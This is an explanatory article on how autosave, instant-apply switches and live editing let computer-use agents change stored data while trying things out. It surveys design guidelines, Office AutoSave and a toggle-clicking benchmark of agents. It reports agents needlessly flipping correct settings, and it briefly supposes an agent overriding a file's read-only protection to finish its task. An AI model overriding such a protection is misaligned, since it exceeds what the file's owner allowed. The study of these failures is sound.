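# Implicit Commits: How AI Agents Change Real State Through Autosave, Instant-Apply Settings and Live Editing

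## What an implicit commit is and why it matters to an agent

An implicit commit is a change that software makes real as a by-product of editing, selecting or leaving a control, without a separate step such as Save, Apply or Submit. Examples include a settings switch that takes effect when someone flips it and a spreadsheet that saves itself every few seconds. With an explicit commit, the older arrangement, edits stay pending until the user takes that separate step.

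The difference matters to computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate software through its screen, mouse and keyboard, or through a browser's page structure. These agents often learn what a control does by trying it, intending to undo the change afterward. Where commits are implicit, the trial may alter real data before the agent undoes it.

The vocabulary comes from databases. According to PostgreSQL's manual page *BEGIN*, each statement is by default its own transaction, which the database commits implicitly as soon as the statement succeeds. After a BEGIN command, the database instead groups statements into one transaction until the user gives an explicit COMMIT or ROLLBACK, and other sessions cannot see the intermediate states. Microsoft's *Glossary (Design basics)* makes a similar distinction for interfaces, between a delayed commit model and an immediate commit model, in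 which changes take effect as soon as users make them. "Implicit commit" is a little broader than "immediate commit" because it also covers software that waits a few seconds, or until the cursor leaves a field, before it saves a change.

### One gesture in two interfaces

Suppose an agent needs to know how a budget's total depends on an interest rate. It changes the rate from 4 to 5 percent, reads the new total, and changes the rate back to 4.

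Suppose first that the rate sits in a dialog box with OK, Cancel and Apply buttons. Microsoft's *Property Windows*, a design guide from the Windows 7 period, specifies what each button should do. Typing 5 only creates a pending change. OK applies any pending changes and closes the window. Apply puts them into effect but leaves the window open, so the user can judge the effect and revise it. Cancel discards pending changes and closes the window. If the dialog previews the total, the agent can type 5, read the preview and press Cancel without changing the stored budget.

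Without a preview, the agent has to press Apply to see the new total. Under Microsoft's rule, Cancel discards only the changes made since the last Apply, so to restore the 4 the agent has to type it in and press Apply again. Fosdick (2009), in *Gnome usability question regarding preference dialog*, pointed out that the guidelines for GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux, instead had Cancel restore the values from when the window opened, even after an Apply. Under both rules, committing a change still took a separate press of a labeled button.

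Now suppose the rate is in a cell of an online spreadsheet that saves automatically, and the agent types 5 and presses Enter. The Office programs described in Microsoft's *What is AutoSave?* save to the original file every few seconds, so the file probably holds the 5 by the time the agent has read the new total. If the agent then corrects the rate to 4, that adds a second write but does not cancel the first. The stored budget is wrong between the two writes, and a colleague who opens it then sees the wrong total.

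| Step | Dialog with Apply and Cancel | Page that saves at once |
|---|---|---|
| Type 5 | Pending in the dialog; the stored rate is still 4 | The stored rate becomes 5, at once or within seconds |
| Read the total | In a preview, or after Apply, which stores the 5 | On the page, probably with the 5 already stored |
| Go back to 4 | Cancel; after an Apply under the Windows rule, type 4 and apply again | Type 4, which is a second write |
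| Values the stored rate went through | 4 throughout, or 4, 5, 4 after an Apply | 4, 5, 4 |

An agent can sometimes tell whether a window commits changes immediately by checking for OK, Cancel and Apply buttons. Microsoft's guide leaves these buttons out of panels that commit immediately. In the animation program Harmony, according to Toon Boom's *Auto Apply Option*, property dialogs apply each change automatically by default, and the Apply and OK buttons appear only when the user turns that option off. This clue is unreliable because one window can mix the two models. In an example from Microsoft's guide, an options dialog has a Cancel button but opens a second window for custom dictionaries, where changes are final as soon as they are made. The guide's remedy is to rename the first window's Cancel button to Close, and that new label is the only notice a user, or an agent reading a screenshot,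 gets.

### Where a change can reach

A change can reach four places:

- the screen, meaning whatever the display shows at the moment;
- the program's memory, which holds the working copy;
- persistent state, which is what the software has stored and will still hold after someone closes the page or program;
- other people and outside systems, such as a colleague with the same document open or a server that acts on the new value.

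Architecting Usability's *Interaction design and usability for data persistence and transactions* (2012) explains how memory and persistent state relate in traditional document software. Editing changes the copy in memory, which then no longer matches the copy on disk. Saving makes the two match again, and closing without saving discards the edits. An explicit commit is thus a separate step that moves edits from memory to persistent state. With an implicit commit, memory and persistent state are still separate, but edits move between them without that step.

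The agent sees only the first place directly. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, give this a compact notation. They write the state of a desktop at time *t* as

$$s_t = (v_t, h_t, p_t, r_t, c_t)$$

where *v* is the visible interface, *h* is hidden application state such as the clipboard and unsaved edits, *p* is persistent files, *r* is the condition of the running programs, and *c* is the context of the task. A screenshot is a rendering of that state, $o_t = R(s_t)$, and the rendering loses information. A saved file and an unsaved one may differ on screen by a single character in the title bar. (When two situations look the same but differ underneath, so that the same next action has different results, the term is state aliasing.) The notation has no separate term for other people or remote systems. That suits a benchmark whose browser tasks need no network and no live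 accounts, but a shared spreadsheet needs the fourth place as well.

A visible change is also poor evidence of a commit. Many programs offer what Microsoft's glossary calls live preview, where resting the pointer on a font shows the text in that font but doesn't change the document until the user chooses the font. An agent would be wrong to assume that these previews are stored, or that a change in the self-saving spreadsheet is only a preview.

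### How saving became continuous

According to a commentary that OSNews readers debated, saving a document from memory to a floppy disk took many seconds in the 1970s and early 1980s. Letting the user choose when to save made sense on such slow hardware.

The arrangement outlasted the floppy disk, and people kept losing work because of it. In *Problems with Save*, Laakso, Laakso and colleagues (2001) observed that even experienced users often lost data because they had not saved often enough, and that novices could not understand why there was one copy in memory and another on disk. They followed the documents of four projects at their own company for six weeks, then built a prototype for Microsoft Word that continuously wrote every change to disk and never asked on closing whether to save. The software designer Alan Cooper had criticized that closing prompt in his book *About Face*, and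 ten years after the book appeared, Coding Horror's *Do You Want to Save?* complained that programs still used it.

Laakso and colleagues also described how saving can do damage. In their example, a customer phones with small changes to a contract, and the user starts editing immediately without first making a new version. The user then presses the save key out of habit and overwrites what may be the last official text. Continuous saving makes such overwriting routine, which is presumably why their prototype kept a list of earlier versions beside the document, each available with one click.

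Apple brought the same pairing to a mass-market operating system. Its *Mac OS X Lion Available Today From the Mac App Store* (2011) announced Auto Save, which saves documents continuously as the user works, and Versions, which records their history. SlashGear's *OSX Lion Features AutoSave And Resume* noted that closing a document no longer prompted the user about saving; a menu offered to lock, duplicate or revert the document instead. PCWorld pointed out that developers had to build Auto Save into each application, so for a time some programs on the same Mac saved automatically and others did not.

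For settings, the argument was more about feedback than lost work. In *An alternative proposal for instant-apply vs. non-instant-apply*, a thread on a GNOME mailing list, one participant observed that nobody can set a volume knob properly without hearing the sound change as it turns. The thread also includes a call to exclude network settings from instant apply, because a half-typed address, applied at once, could be "totally incorrect and dangerous".

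Autosave protects users from losing work in a power cut, but they can no longer count on closing a file to discard their changes. Under manual saving, a person could type anything in a file, close it, answer No when asked to save, and be certain that the file was unchanged. In a support thread titled *saving files unintentionally*, a text editor user described closing a window to get rid of accidental typing, only to find that the program had kept it. The reply pointed to a macOS setting that restores the prompt to save. A person who runs into this once can change the setting or remember the behavior, but an agent starting on an unfamiliar machine has no such memory unless someone supplies it.

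### Why an agent tries things out

A computer-use agent works in a loop, which developers' manuals describe in similar ways. In OpenAI's *Computer use*, a controlling program sends the model a task. The model usually asks for a screenshot first, then returns one or more actions, such as clicking at a certain position or typing a string. The program carries out the actions in order, takes a new screenshot and sends it back. This repeats until the model returns no more actions.

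Trial and correction are nearly built into this design. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* warns that its model, Claude, sometimes assumes an action has succeeded without checking. It suggests instructing the model to take a screenshot after each step, judge whether the outcome was right, and try again if it was not. This is good advice in unfamiliar software, where a label like "Compact view" or "Sync contacts" gives only a rough idea of the effect, a manual may not exist, and one click and a screenshot will often show what the setting does. People work the same way, and Microsoft's guide says the Apply button is for applying a change, evaluating it, and adjusting it.

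However, the strategy depends on being able to go back without consequences. Two features of the loop make relying on this riskier for an agent than for a person. First, software that saves every few seconds may well save while the model is still interpreting the screenshot. Second, both companies' current tools let the model return several actions at once, such as a click, some typed text and then a screenshot, so the model makes no decision between the typing and the screenshot. If the typing went into a page that saves immediately, the first image the model receives may already show a stored change.

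### A rule with no final click to attach to

A common safeguard is to have the agent stop just before the step that counts. 9to5Google (2026) describes a simple version in auto browse, the feature that lets Google's Gemini model operate the Chrome browser. The user personally has to press the buy button in a shop or the post button on social media. The rule works in a shop because nothing is ordered until the button is pressed, and anyone can empty the basket before then.

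The self-saving budget has no such button. An agent following the rule "ask before the final click" will type 5, read the total, type 4 and finish the task without ever having to ask. Asking at the end is too late because the edits have already been saved. Asking before every edit would solve this, but the user would have to approve each cell, which defeats the purpose of handing over the work. Developers can instead base the rule on an action's effect. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, for example, lists modifying the user's data among the actions that call for confirmation. Such a rule works without a button, but the agent must know before it types that its edit will be saved, and a screenshot may not show that.

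The consequences of trying out a change therefore depend on the interface, and three questions help identify them. The first is when the software saves the change: at each keystroke, when the cursor leaves the field, after a few seconds, or only when the agent presses a button. The agent can back out without consequences only before that point. The second is who or what can see the change, and how soon. A font size on a private laptop may save instantly and affect nobody else, while a figure in a shared budget may reach a colleague before the agent has finished reading it. The third is what remains after the agent changes the value back. Restoring the 4 percent rate corrects the cell, but the 5 may remain in a version history, in a notification, or in a decision someone made while it was there.

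## Switches and settings that take effect at once

A phone's Wi-Fi switch has no Save button, and sliding it to off drops the connection a moment later. It is an instant-apply control, which means a new value takes effect when someone changes it. Changing such a control is the easiest implicit commit for an agent to make by accident, because a single click both tries the setting and commits it.

### What a switch is supposed to mean

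By convention, a switch acts immediately and a checkbox waits until the user presses Save, so an agent could use the type of control to predict whether a click will take effect at once. Many organizations include this rule in their design systems, the published guidelines and ready-made components their staff use to build interfaces. GitHub Primer's *ToggleSwitch* treats switches as instant-save controls and reserves checkboxes for selections that need an explicit save. Under PatternFly's *Switch*, a switch should change an option and save it in one step, and a checkbox should not. Dynatrace's *Switch* recommends a checkbox whenever a Submit button follows. In the Mesa Design System's table of when each control takes effect, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, only the toggle switch acts immediately, while radio buttons and checkboxes wait for a submit button.

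The usual reason given for making toggle switches take effect at once is that light switches do. *When to use toggle switches?*, the software company Yoast's review of its own settings pages, quotes a guideline by Alita Joyce of the Nielsen Norman Group, a user experience consultancy. Joyce wrote that toggle switches "should take immediate effect", without a click on Save or Submit, because software should match the real world. The journal article *Designing User Interface Toggles for Usability* dates Joyce's guideline to 2018 and reports that two international standards on interface controls described toggle buttons but not toggle switches. The convention seems to be based mostly on guidelines like Joyce's, and software still works if a developer ignores it.

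GitHub Primer's *Edit* makes explicit saving the default for anything a person has written or configured, so that people can check a change before they apply it. Keyboard users need this most, because if a drop-down list saves on every change, stepping through the options with the arrow keys just to read them may select and save each one. An agent that works through key presses would have the same problem. In its guidance on saving, GitHub Primer therefore calls for an explicit save on drop-down lists in forms. It allows automatic saving for some single-choice menus, which it compares to a radio dial that plays a station as soon as someone selects it.

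Design systems also disagree about whether to show a confirmation after a control saves a change. Grafana's *Save* limits autosave to fields with little impact and requires a small notification once the save succeeds. GitHub Primer recommends omitting the confirmation where the change is plainly visible, since people could mistake it for a sign that their entry is valid. An agent that waits for a "Saved" message will therefore not find one in some software, even though the software has stored the change.

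### Where practice departs from the convention

Yoast's review found no clear pattern in how the company used switches. *Design Pattern Library*, a planning note from another software company, GitLab, called the experience of using GitLab's settings pages inconsistent because some saved automatically and others needed a click on Save.

On desktop computers, even the meaning of a checkbox varies. Older guidelines for GNOME, the Linux desktop, favored instant apply for whole windows. Their page on *Check Boxes* says to update a setting immediately when someone clicks its box in an instant-apply window. An agent that had learned from GitHub's rule to treat checkboxes as safe to try would be wrong there. GNOME's current guidelines generally prefer switches, which reduces the conflict, but they still permit checkboxes where a switch does not seem appropriate.

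*Utility Windows*, another page of the older GNOME guidelines, makes two exceptions to instant apply, for changes that take more than about a second and for settings that have to change together, such as the hostname and proxy fields of a network window. Applying those settings one at a time could leave the system unstable. If only a few controls in a window meet these conditions, the page recommends grouping them with their own Apply button and leaving the rest instant. GitHub's rule forbids this mixture within one form. In such a GNOME window, an agent can't infer from an Apply button how the controls outside the button's group behave.

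KDE, another Linux desktop, mostly uses Apply buttons. Savolainen (2023), in *Bluetooth Configure page has no apply button*, reported an exception and asked for the button to be added for consistency. Nate Graham of KDE replied that the page applied changes instantly for technical reasons, that the button was left out intentionally, and that several other pages worked the same way. Two years earlier, ifs6nmho (2021), in *Ditch the "ok" and "apply" buttons*, had asked KDE to drop the buttons, and a developer answered that the change was too large for a bug report. Some KDE developers still wanted to move toward instant settings, and KDE's patch *Some applications don't want the wait for apply / ok / cancel* was a first step. Its description lists Android and iOS among the systems that already save settings this way.

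Bizyaev (2021), in *Enabling Reboot to UEFI shouldn't trigger "Unsaved changes" when closing the KCM*, described a KDE checkbox that makes the computer open its firmware setup screen at the next restart. Ticking it and entering a password commits the change immediately, while the other settings on the page wait for Apply. When the user closes the window, the program warns about unsaved changes, but the box stays ticked even if the user discards them. An agent that ticked the box and then pressed Discard would have good reason to believe it had withdrawn the change. At the next restart, the computer would open the firmware menu, where software running on the desktop cannot operate. Graham confirmed the fault and traced it to placing one control that takes effect immediately among ones that wait for Apply. Another user reported in 2024 that the fault was still there.

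Software can also store a setting before acting on it. In a 2011 bug report to GNOME, Jean-François Fortin Tam objected to switches for several settings because most of them had no immediately visible effect and applied only at the next login. Someone who flips such a setting back before logging out may avoid any effect, even though the software has already stored the change. For shorter delays, current GNOME guidelines let a switch's knob move at once and its background color change only when the service has started. An agent that takes a screenshot in between might conclude that its click failed and click again, which would reverse the change.

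### The state control benchmark

In *See, Think, Act*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) built a test from phone screenshots to measure whether agents click a toggle only when they should. Their toggles include checkboxes and two-state buttons as well as sliding switches.

They started with screenshots from six public datasets, selecting those whose instructions contained phrases such as "turn on" or "disable". A program outlined the clickable elements on each screen. Two AI models that can read images, Qwen-2-VL-72B and GLM-4V, then judged separately whether each outlined element was a toggle. For each toggle, both models also named its function and judged whether it was on or off. The researchers kept an item only where the two models agreed. This left 40,918 labeled toggles, each recorded as

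$$\langle s, b, \sigma, f \rangle$$

where *s* is the screenshot, *b* is the box around the toggle, *σ* is its state (1 for on, 0 for off) and *f* is its function.

Each record produces two samples with the same screenshot and opposite instructions. If notifications are on, the "positive" instruction is to turn them off, and the right answer is to click the toggle. The "negative" instruction is to turn them on, and the right answer is to declare the task complete without clicking. An agent therefore cannot do well by always clicking. The 40,918 records yield 81,836 samples, 73,652 for training and 8,184 for testing. Most of the test samples (7,558) come from one of the six datasets, Android in the Wild, which limits the variety of screens.

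The main measure is the overall action match rate, the share of samples in which the agent chose the right action and, if that was a click, put it in the right place. Wu and colleagues allowed a click to miss by no more than 4 percent of the screen, against the 14 percent common in other tests, because toggles are small. Positive and negative samples are equally numerous, so the overall rate is the average of the rates for the two halves:

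$$\text{overall match} = \frac{\text{positive match} + \text{negative match}}{2}$$

For GPT-5 that is (15.30 + 58.80) / 2 = 37.05 percent. Other measures count how often an agent clicked at all, how often it wrongly declared a positive task complete, and how often it clicked when the setting was already right. The last measure counts only the needless clicks that would have hit the toggle. The results below, in percent, are for agents without extra training or special prompts.

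| Agent | Overall match | Clicked when a click was needed | Hit the toggle when a click was needed | Clicked when already right | Hit the toggle when already right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 37.1 | 91.9 | 15.3 | 36.1 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 | 97.0 | 6.6 | 48.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3 | 98.9 | 21.9 | 60.1 | 9.3 |
| Qwen-2-VL-72B | 66.4 | 96.2 | 53.9 | 20.7 | 6.3 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 64.1 | 95.4 | 60.0 | 30.7 | 11.1 |
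| GUI-R1-7B | 54.1 | 97.6 | 49.3 | 40.4 | 12.6 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 53.6 | 95.0 | 49.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 47.5 | 94.3 | 54.9 | 48.3 | 17.6 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 44.0 | 98.5 | 52.1 | 64.1 | 28.7 |

### Missing the switch and clicking it needlessly

An agent that never clicked anything and declared every task complete would score 50 percent on this test. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below that, mainly because they missed the toggle. When a click was needed, GPT-5 clicked 92 percent of the time but hit the toggle only 15 percent of the time. The setup may explain some of these misses, because Wu and colleagues ran these three general-purpose models with a prompt written for a different agent, UI-TARS. The models might have aimed better through their makers' own computer-use tools.

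All nine agents were prone to clicking when the setting was already right, which commits an unwanted change. GPT-5 did this in 36 percent of the negative samples and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 60 percent. The opposite mistake, declaring a task complete when it needed a click, stayed below 4 percent for every agent. The agents evidently treated an instruction that mentioned a switch as a reason to click it.

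Because GPT-5 aimed poorly, its needless clicks hit the toggle in only 3 percent of the negative samples. With perfect aim, they would have switched more than a third of these already correct settings to the wrong value. A model that aimed better without also checking the current state would therefore cause more unwanted changes, even as its overall score rose. A missed click can also do harm on a page full of instant-apply switches, where it may land on a neighboring one. The benchmark cannot detect this because its screenshots are static and its last measure counts only hits on the intended toggle.

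Wu and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt to check the switch first. GPT-5's needless clicks fell from 36 to 15 percent and Gemini's from 60 to 33 percent, while AgentCPM-GUI and Qwen-2-VL hardly changed. The researchers concluded that prompting brings no fundamental improvement. That is fair for the overall score, where GPT-5 reached only 46 percent because the instruction did almost nothing to help it click in the right place. But roughly halving needless clicks in two models with a few added sentences is useful to anyone worried about unwanted changes.

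Another experiment helps explain why prompting often fell short. The researchers put the toggle's correct current state in the prompt, so the open models didn't have to read it from the image. Qwen-2-VL's rate of needless clicks fell from 21 to 8 percent. OS-Atlas still clicked needlessly 62 percent of the time, almost as often as before, so reading the image more accurately would not have been enough to fix the problem.

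### Training agents to compare before they click

Wu and colleagues' own method, State-aware Reasoning or StaR, has three steps. The agent reads the toggle's current state from the screenshot, works out the desired state from the instruction, and compares the two. If *σ* is the current state and *σ<sub>u</sub>* the one the user wants, the rule is

$$
\text{action} =
\begin{cases}
\text{click}, & \sigma \ne \sigma_u \\
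\text{declare complete}, & \sigma = \sigma_u
\end{cases}
$$

Although a programmer could write the three steps in one line, the agents learned them only through training. When the researchers described the steps in a prompt, OS-Atlas still clicked needlessly in half of the negative samples. They then trained four open models on the benchmark's training samples, rewritten to include the three steps, and on more general phone tasks to preserve the models' other skills. Needless clicks fell to between 2.5 and 3.7 percent in all four.

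The paper's abstract reports an improvement of over 30 percent, meaning percentage points of overall match, but only two of the four models improved that much. OS-Atlas gained 35.8 points and UI-TARS 30.4, while GUI-Owl gained 24.0 and AgentCPM-GUI 14.9. The share of positive tasks that OS-Atlas wrongly declared complete also rose slightly, from 1.3 to 4.2 percent. To test whether every step was necessary, the researchers trained OS-Atlas without the first or the second. Its rate of needless clicks was 3.5 percent with the full method, 16 percent without reading the current state, and 14 percent without working out the desired state.

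The labels deserve some caution. The researchers checked 200 samples by hand and found the function right in 92.5 percent and the state right in 91 percent. A wrong state label spoils both samples in a pair, because the benchmark then expects a click where none is needed and no click where one is. They had estimated beforehand how accurate the labels would be. If two annotators are right with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and make their mistakes independently, multiplying their odds of being right gives the odds for a label they agree on. The share $p$ of correct labels among those then follows from

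$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_1}{1-p_1} \cdot \frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

With the measured values of 0.81 and 0.80, the odds are about 17 to 1, which puts $p$ between 94 and 95 percent. The hand check came out a little lower, possibly by chance or because the two models tended to make the same mistakes.

If 9 percent of the state labels are wrong, an agent that read every switch correctly would choose the expected action only about 91 percent of the time. The trained agents chose it about 96 percent of the time, which suggests, even allowing for the small sample, that they learned some of the labeling models' mistakes along with the rule. Qwen-2-VL, the strongest agent without training, was also one of the two labeling models, which probably inflates its score.

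A test on a working phone system is better evidence. Wu and colleagues set 20 tasks on an Android emulator, including some where the setting was already right. After training, OS-Atlas went from 2 successes to 11 and AgentCPM-GUI from 4 to 8.5, with half credit for a task half done. UI-TARS went from 7 to 8, too small a gain to mean much. In one task, the untrained OS-Atlas was told to "turn wifi on" when Wi-Fi was already on. It misread the switch as off and clicked it, which turned Wi-Fi off. It then kept switching Wi-Fi on and off and never finished. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages should not be taken as the error rates of current agents.

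### An agent that flips notifications off and on

A milder case than the Wi-Fi loop would be easier to overlook. The Intelligence Community Design System's *Switch*, a British government guideline, shows an example panel with switches for notifications, don't disturb and night mode. The panel includes a notice that changes will take place immediately. If a user tells an agent to "make sure notifications are on" and they already are, the agent should read the switch and leave it alone.

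| Step | Notifications on screen | Stored setting |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the panel | On | On |
| It clicks the switch, expecting to turn notifications on | Off | Off |
| It reads the new screenshot and notices the mistake | Off | Off |
| It clicks again | On | On |
| It reports that notifications are on | On | On |

The report at the end is true, but the software committed each click as it happened, so the agent could not cancel a change before it took effect. Notifications were off while the model interpreted the screenshot, and if an urgent message arrived in those seconds, the user may not have received an alert. The second click turns on future notifications but may not deliver the missed one. Wu and colleagues' test would count the first click as an error, but a test that compared only the final setting with the instruction would not detect it.

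Who might notice a change depends on the switch. Changing notifications on a personal phone probably affects only the owner. A switch labeled "Admin edit permission", one of PatternFly's sample labels, could lock colleagues out of their work while it was off. Even if the agent restored the setting before anyone complained, an administrator could already have lost an edit.

People often flip settings back and forth, and for many settings this does no harm. In the mailing-list thread on GNOME's preference windows to which Fosdick contributed, one participant described the normal use of instant apply as clicking a checkbox, seeing the change, deciding against it, and clicking again. This works well for a toolbar's appearance, but it depends on the second click undoing everything the first one did, which may not happen when a setting does more than store a value.

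A post on a GNOME developers' blog gives the example of GDM, the program that runs the login screen. Changing its settings could start or stop X servers, the programs that draw windows on the display. The author did not want that to happen while someone clicked through the checkboxes, so they proposed a window that applied all its changes together when it closed. When an X server stops, the programs displayed through it normally close too, and unsaved work in them can be lost. Ticking the box again may start a new server, but it does not bring back the programs or the work.

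Turning off a switch that controls a group of settings can erase the individual choices within it. Suppose a user receives alerts for direct messages but not for newsletters, and one master switch controls both. If turning it off clears those choices, turning it on again may enable both kinds of alert. GitHub Primer advises against using a switch for mixed values like these, and recommends a button that stores the individual states. An agent cannot tell from the master switch whether the developer followed that advice.

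Settings with more than two values are even harder to restore, because the control does not show the previous value. In a KDE mailing-list debate, one contributor argued that instant apply forces developers to provide undo, which lets people explore safely. Another disagreed, noting that the Mac's desktop background setting applied instantly and had no undo. An agent that tries a new background color there can go back only if it recorded the old color before its first click.

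## Microsoft Office AutoSave and the what-if edit

An agent that tries out a new value in a spreadsheet cell can normally restore the old one with undo, even if it did not record it. But AutoSave, a feature of Word, Excel and PowerPoint, may save the trial value before the agent undoes the change. AutoSave is on by default for files stored on OneDrive and SharePoint Online, Microsoft's cloud storage services. Files on the computer's own disk still have to be saved manually.

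### How AutoSave works

In a note for developers, Microsoft explains that a single change is enough to start a save. The program then keeps trying to save the file until no unsaved changes remain.

For cloud files, Microsoft also replaced the Save As command in the File menu with Save a Copy. With Save As, a user could edit first and then choose which file would receive the changes. Save a Copy protects the original only if the user chooses it before editing, because otherwise AutoSave has already saved the edits to the original.

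Microsoft's web programs offered co-authoring, in which several people edit one file at the same time, before its desktop programs did. Co-authoring reached desktop Excel in March 2017, according to eWeek's *Spreadsheet Co-authoring Comes to Microsoft Excel on Windows Desktop* (2017), and let people see each other's changes within seconds. MrExcel's *Excel 2024* explains that AutoSave makes this possible.

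According to UW-Stevens Point's help page *Understanding Microsoft Office 365 AutoSave*, AutoSave is always on in the web versions and has no switch, so an agent working in a browser cannot turn it off. Desktop programs have a switch at the top left of the window, but it may be missing if the user has no subscription and so no AutoSave. A missing switch alone therefore does not show whether AutoSave is on.

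AutoSave can be off even when a file is stored in the cloud. Microsoft lists exceptions, including older formats such as .xls and files in a OneDrive folder that has stopped synchronizing. Microsoft also says AutoSave stays off for files that contain macros, which are small programs inside a document, until the user removes the macros.

Excel for Windows sometimes displays a list of edits that have not yet reached the cloud. According to Microsoft's *Get help with unsaved changes in Excel*, this list omits formatting and filtering, and it can include edits that did reach the cloud if Excel never received confirmation. An agent that finds its what-if edit on the list therefore cannot be sure that the edit is still private.

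### Four habits that AutoSave disrupts

Microsoft's *What you should know about AutoSave*, a 2019 guide for administrators, describes four ways of working that can go wrong when AutoSave is on. One is the what-if edit, in which someone tries hypothetical figures in a budget and plans to discard them by closing the file, but AutoSave has already saved them.

AutoSave can also overwrite an old report that someone is using as a template. If they open last quarter's earnings report, type in the new figures and then make a copy, the changes end up in both files. MrExcel's *Excel 2020* says the damage starts with the first edit, when typing "February" over "January" in the first cell begins to destroy the January report. Microsoft added a reminder to its programs for people who make the copy too late.

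Sorting or filtering a shared dashboard can change what everyone else sees. An agent could easily cause this while answering a question. For example, it might sort a sales table to find the best region without regarding that as an edit. A filter would be especially hard to trace afterward because Show Changes, Excel's record of recent edits, includes sorting but not filtering, according to Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel*.

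The last case is a finalized or published file, where AutoSave stores an accidental keystroke as readily as a deliberate correction.

### Testing a 10 percent rent rise

Suppose a team has a monthly budget of $10,000. Its rent is $4,000 and its other costs are $5,700, for a total of $9,700. A user asks an agent whether the budget would cover a 10 percent rent increase. The agent opens the live workbook, types 4,400 over the 4,000, reads the new total of $10,100 and presses undo. It correctly reports that the budget would be $100 short.

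Microsoft specifies only that AutoSave saves every few seconds. For illustration, assume that each change takes 3 seconds to reach the stored file, and that the agent needs 8 seconds to take a screenshot, interpret it and press undo.

| Time | Event | Total on the agent's screen | Total in the stored file |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0 s | The agent enters 4,400 | $10,100 | $9,700 |
| 3 s | AutoSave stores the trial | $10,100 | $10,100 |
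| 8 s | The agent presses undo | $9,700 | $10,100 |
| 11 s | AutoSave stores the restored rent | $9,700 | $9,700 |

The stored file is wrong for 8 seconds, including 3 seconds in which the agent's own screen already looks right. If the agent presses undo at time $u$, and the two saves take $d_1$ and $d_2$ seconds, the stored file is wrong for

$$u + d_2 - d_1$$

seconds, provided that the first save happens before the undo. When the two delays are equal, this is simply the time the agent took to read the total and react. An agent that pressed undo within the first 3 seconds might avoid storing the trial at all. A network failure between the two saves would have the opposite effect, leaving the 4,400 in the cloud at least until the connection returned.

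A colleague who already had the workbook open could see the $10,100 within seconds, as could one who opened it between seconds 3 and 11. Either might conclude that the team had overspent, or copy the figure into an email, where the agent's undo would not correct it.

A workbook that takes figures from the budget through linked formulas could hold the wrong total for much longer. According to Microsoft's *Manage workbook links*, desktop workbooks normally refresh their links when someone opens them or requests a refresh, and one setting makes the refresh on opening automatic. If a company summary had that setting and a manager opened it at second 6, it could pull in the $10,100 total and keep it until the next refresh, even though the budget was correct again by second 11.

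Links do not always work this way. In *Excel workbook links?*, MeaclH described a test on an Excel forum. Changes to the source appeared in the linked workbook immediately when both were open in desktop Excel. When the linked workbook was open in a browser, AutoSave did not trigger the update, and changes appeared only after someone manually saved the source or closed it. In that setup, the linked workbook might never have shown the trial rent. This was one user's test, so an agent should not count on the same result elsewhere.

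The trial might also trigger notifications. According to a forum reply in *Sharepoint rule for modified file*, a SharePoint rule that responds to modified files runs on every autosave. If the team had such a rule to email its members, they could receive an email about a change the agent had already undone.

### What remains after undo

Undo usually restores the 4,000, but AutoSave can interfere with it. Microsoft warns that some Excel add-ins run code at each save, and that this code can clear the undo history. An add-in might write to a log sheet in the workbook before every save, for instance. When people saved manually, the code ran only when they chose to save, but AutoSave can trigger it between the agent's edit and its attempt to undo.

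The agent could then undo the edit by typing 4,000 again, as long as the cell had contained a plain number. If it had contained a formula that took the rent from a lease sheet, typing 4,000 would restore the total but not the formula. The budget would look right until the lease changed, and then the rent would not update.

An edit can leave a record even after it is successfully undone. According to Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook*, Show Changes lists who changed a cell in the past 365 days, when they changed it, and what it contained before. The what-if edit would probably appear there, perhaps under the name of the user whose account the agent was using. Someone can clear the list in the web version of Excel, but Microsoft notes that revision logs and the version history may still show the changes.

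With manual saving, closing the workbook without saving would have avoided all of this. The stored file would have kept the 4,000 throughout, and no SharePoint rule would have run.

### What each remedy protects

Microsoft's remedies work at different times, and only one of them helps after the trial has been stored.

| Remedy | When to apply it | What it protects | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
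| Save a Copy | Before the first edit | The original file and everyone who reads it | The agent may edit the wrong file or leave the copy behind |
| Turn AutoSave off | Before the first edit, in a desktop program | The stored file, if the agent then closes without saving | Turning AutoSave on again too early saves the trial |
| Always Open Read-Only | Before others open the file | Dashboards and finalized files, from accidental edits | Anyone with permission can still choose to edit |
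| Version history | After an unwanted save | People who open the file later | Restoring an old version can discard newer work |

Save a Copy suits an agent best because it also works in a browser. Microsoft's *Save a copy before editing to prevent changing the original file* gives the example of Todd, a new manager who wants to reuse a colleague's budget report. He saves a copy to his own OneDrive before he changes anything, and Excel then opens the copy. An agent that did the same could try any number of rents without changing the original. For a total this simple, it could also add 400 to 9,700 without editing the workbook.

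Turning AutoSave off takes more care. Microsoft recommends switching it off before a what-if edit, then closing the file and clicking No when asked to save. AutoSave then stays off for that file whenever the same user reopens it, so an agent that didn't turn it back on would leave the user without continuous saving, possibly for months. If the agent turned it on while the cell still held 4,400, the program would save the trial value. The safe order is to close the file without saving, reopen it and then turn AutoSave on.

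The file's owner can turn on Always Open Read-Only, but it protects the file only until a reader chooses to edit. An agent intent on finishing its task might do so. Sharing the file without edit permission, which Microsoft also suggests, protects it better.

Version history can repair a single file, but it does not keep a version for every save. Microsoft says that AutoSave adds a version after the first changes in an editing session and then only about every 10 minutes. Suppose an agent starts entering invoices at 9:00, tries the higher rent at 9:08 and forgets to undo it. The latest version without the higher rent may date from 9:00, and restoring it would also remove eight minutes of invoices. The agent would do better to open the old version in a separate window, check what the rent cell contained and correct only that cell. Microsoft's *Collaborate on Excel workbooks at the same time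 with co-authoring* advises waiting until other people have finished editing before restoring a version.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

AutoSave used to start only after someone had stored a file in the cloud. In *Save new files automatically to the cloud in Word for Windows*, Munoz (2025), a product manager at Microsoft, announced that Word would now create new documents there with AutoSave on. Users can turn this off. If someone closes a new document without having saved it manually, Word asks whether to keep or discard it, so an agent can still discard an experiment in a new document. Word does not offer this choice for existing files. Munoz said similar functionality would come to Excel and PowerPoint later that year.

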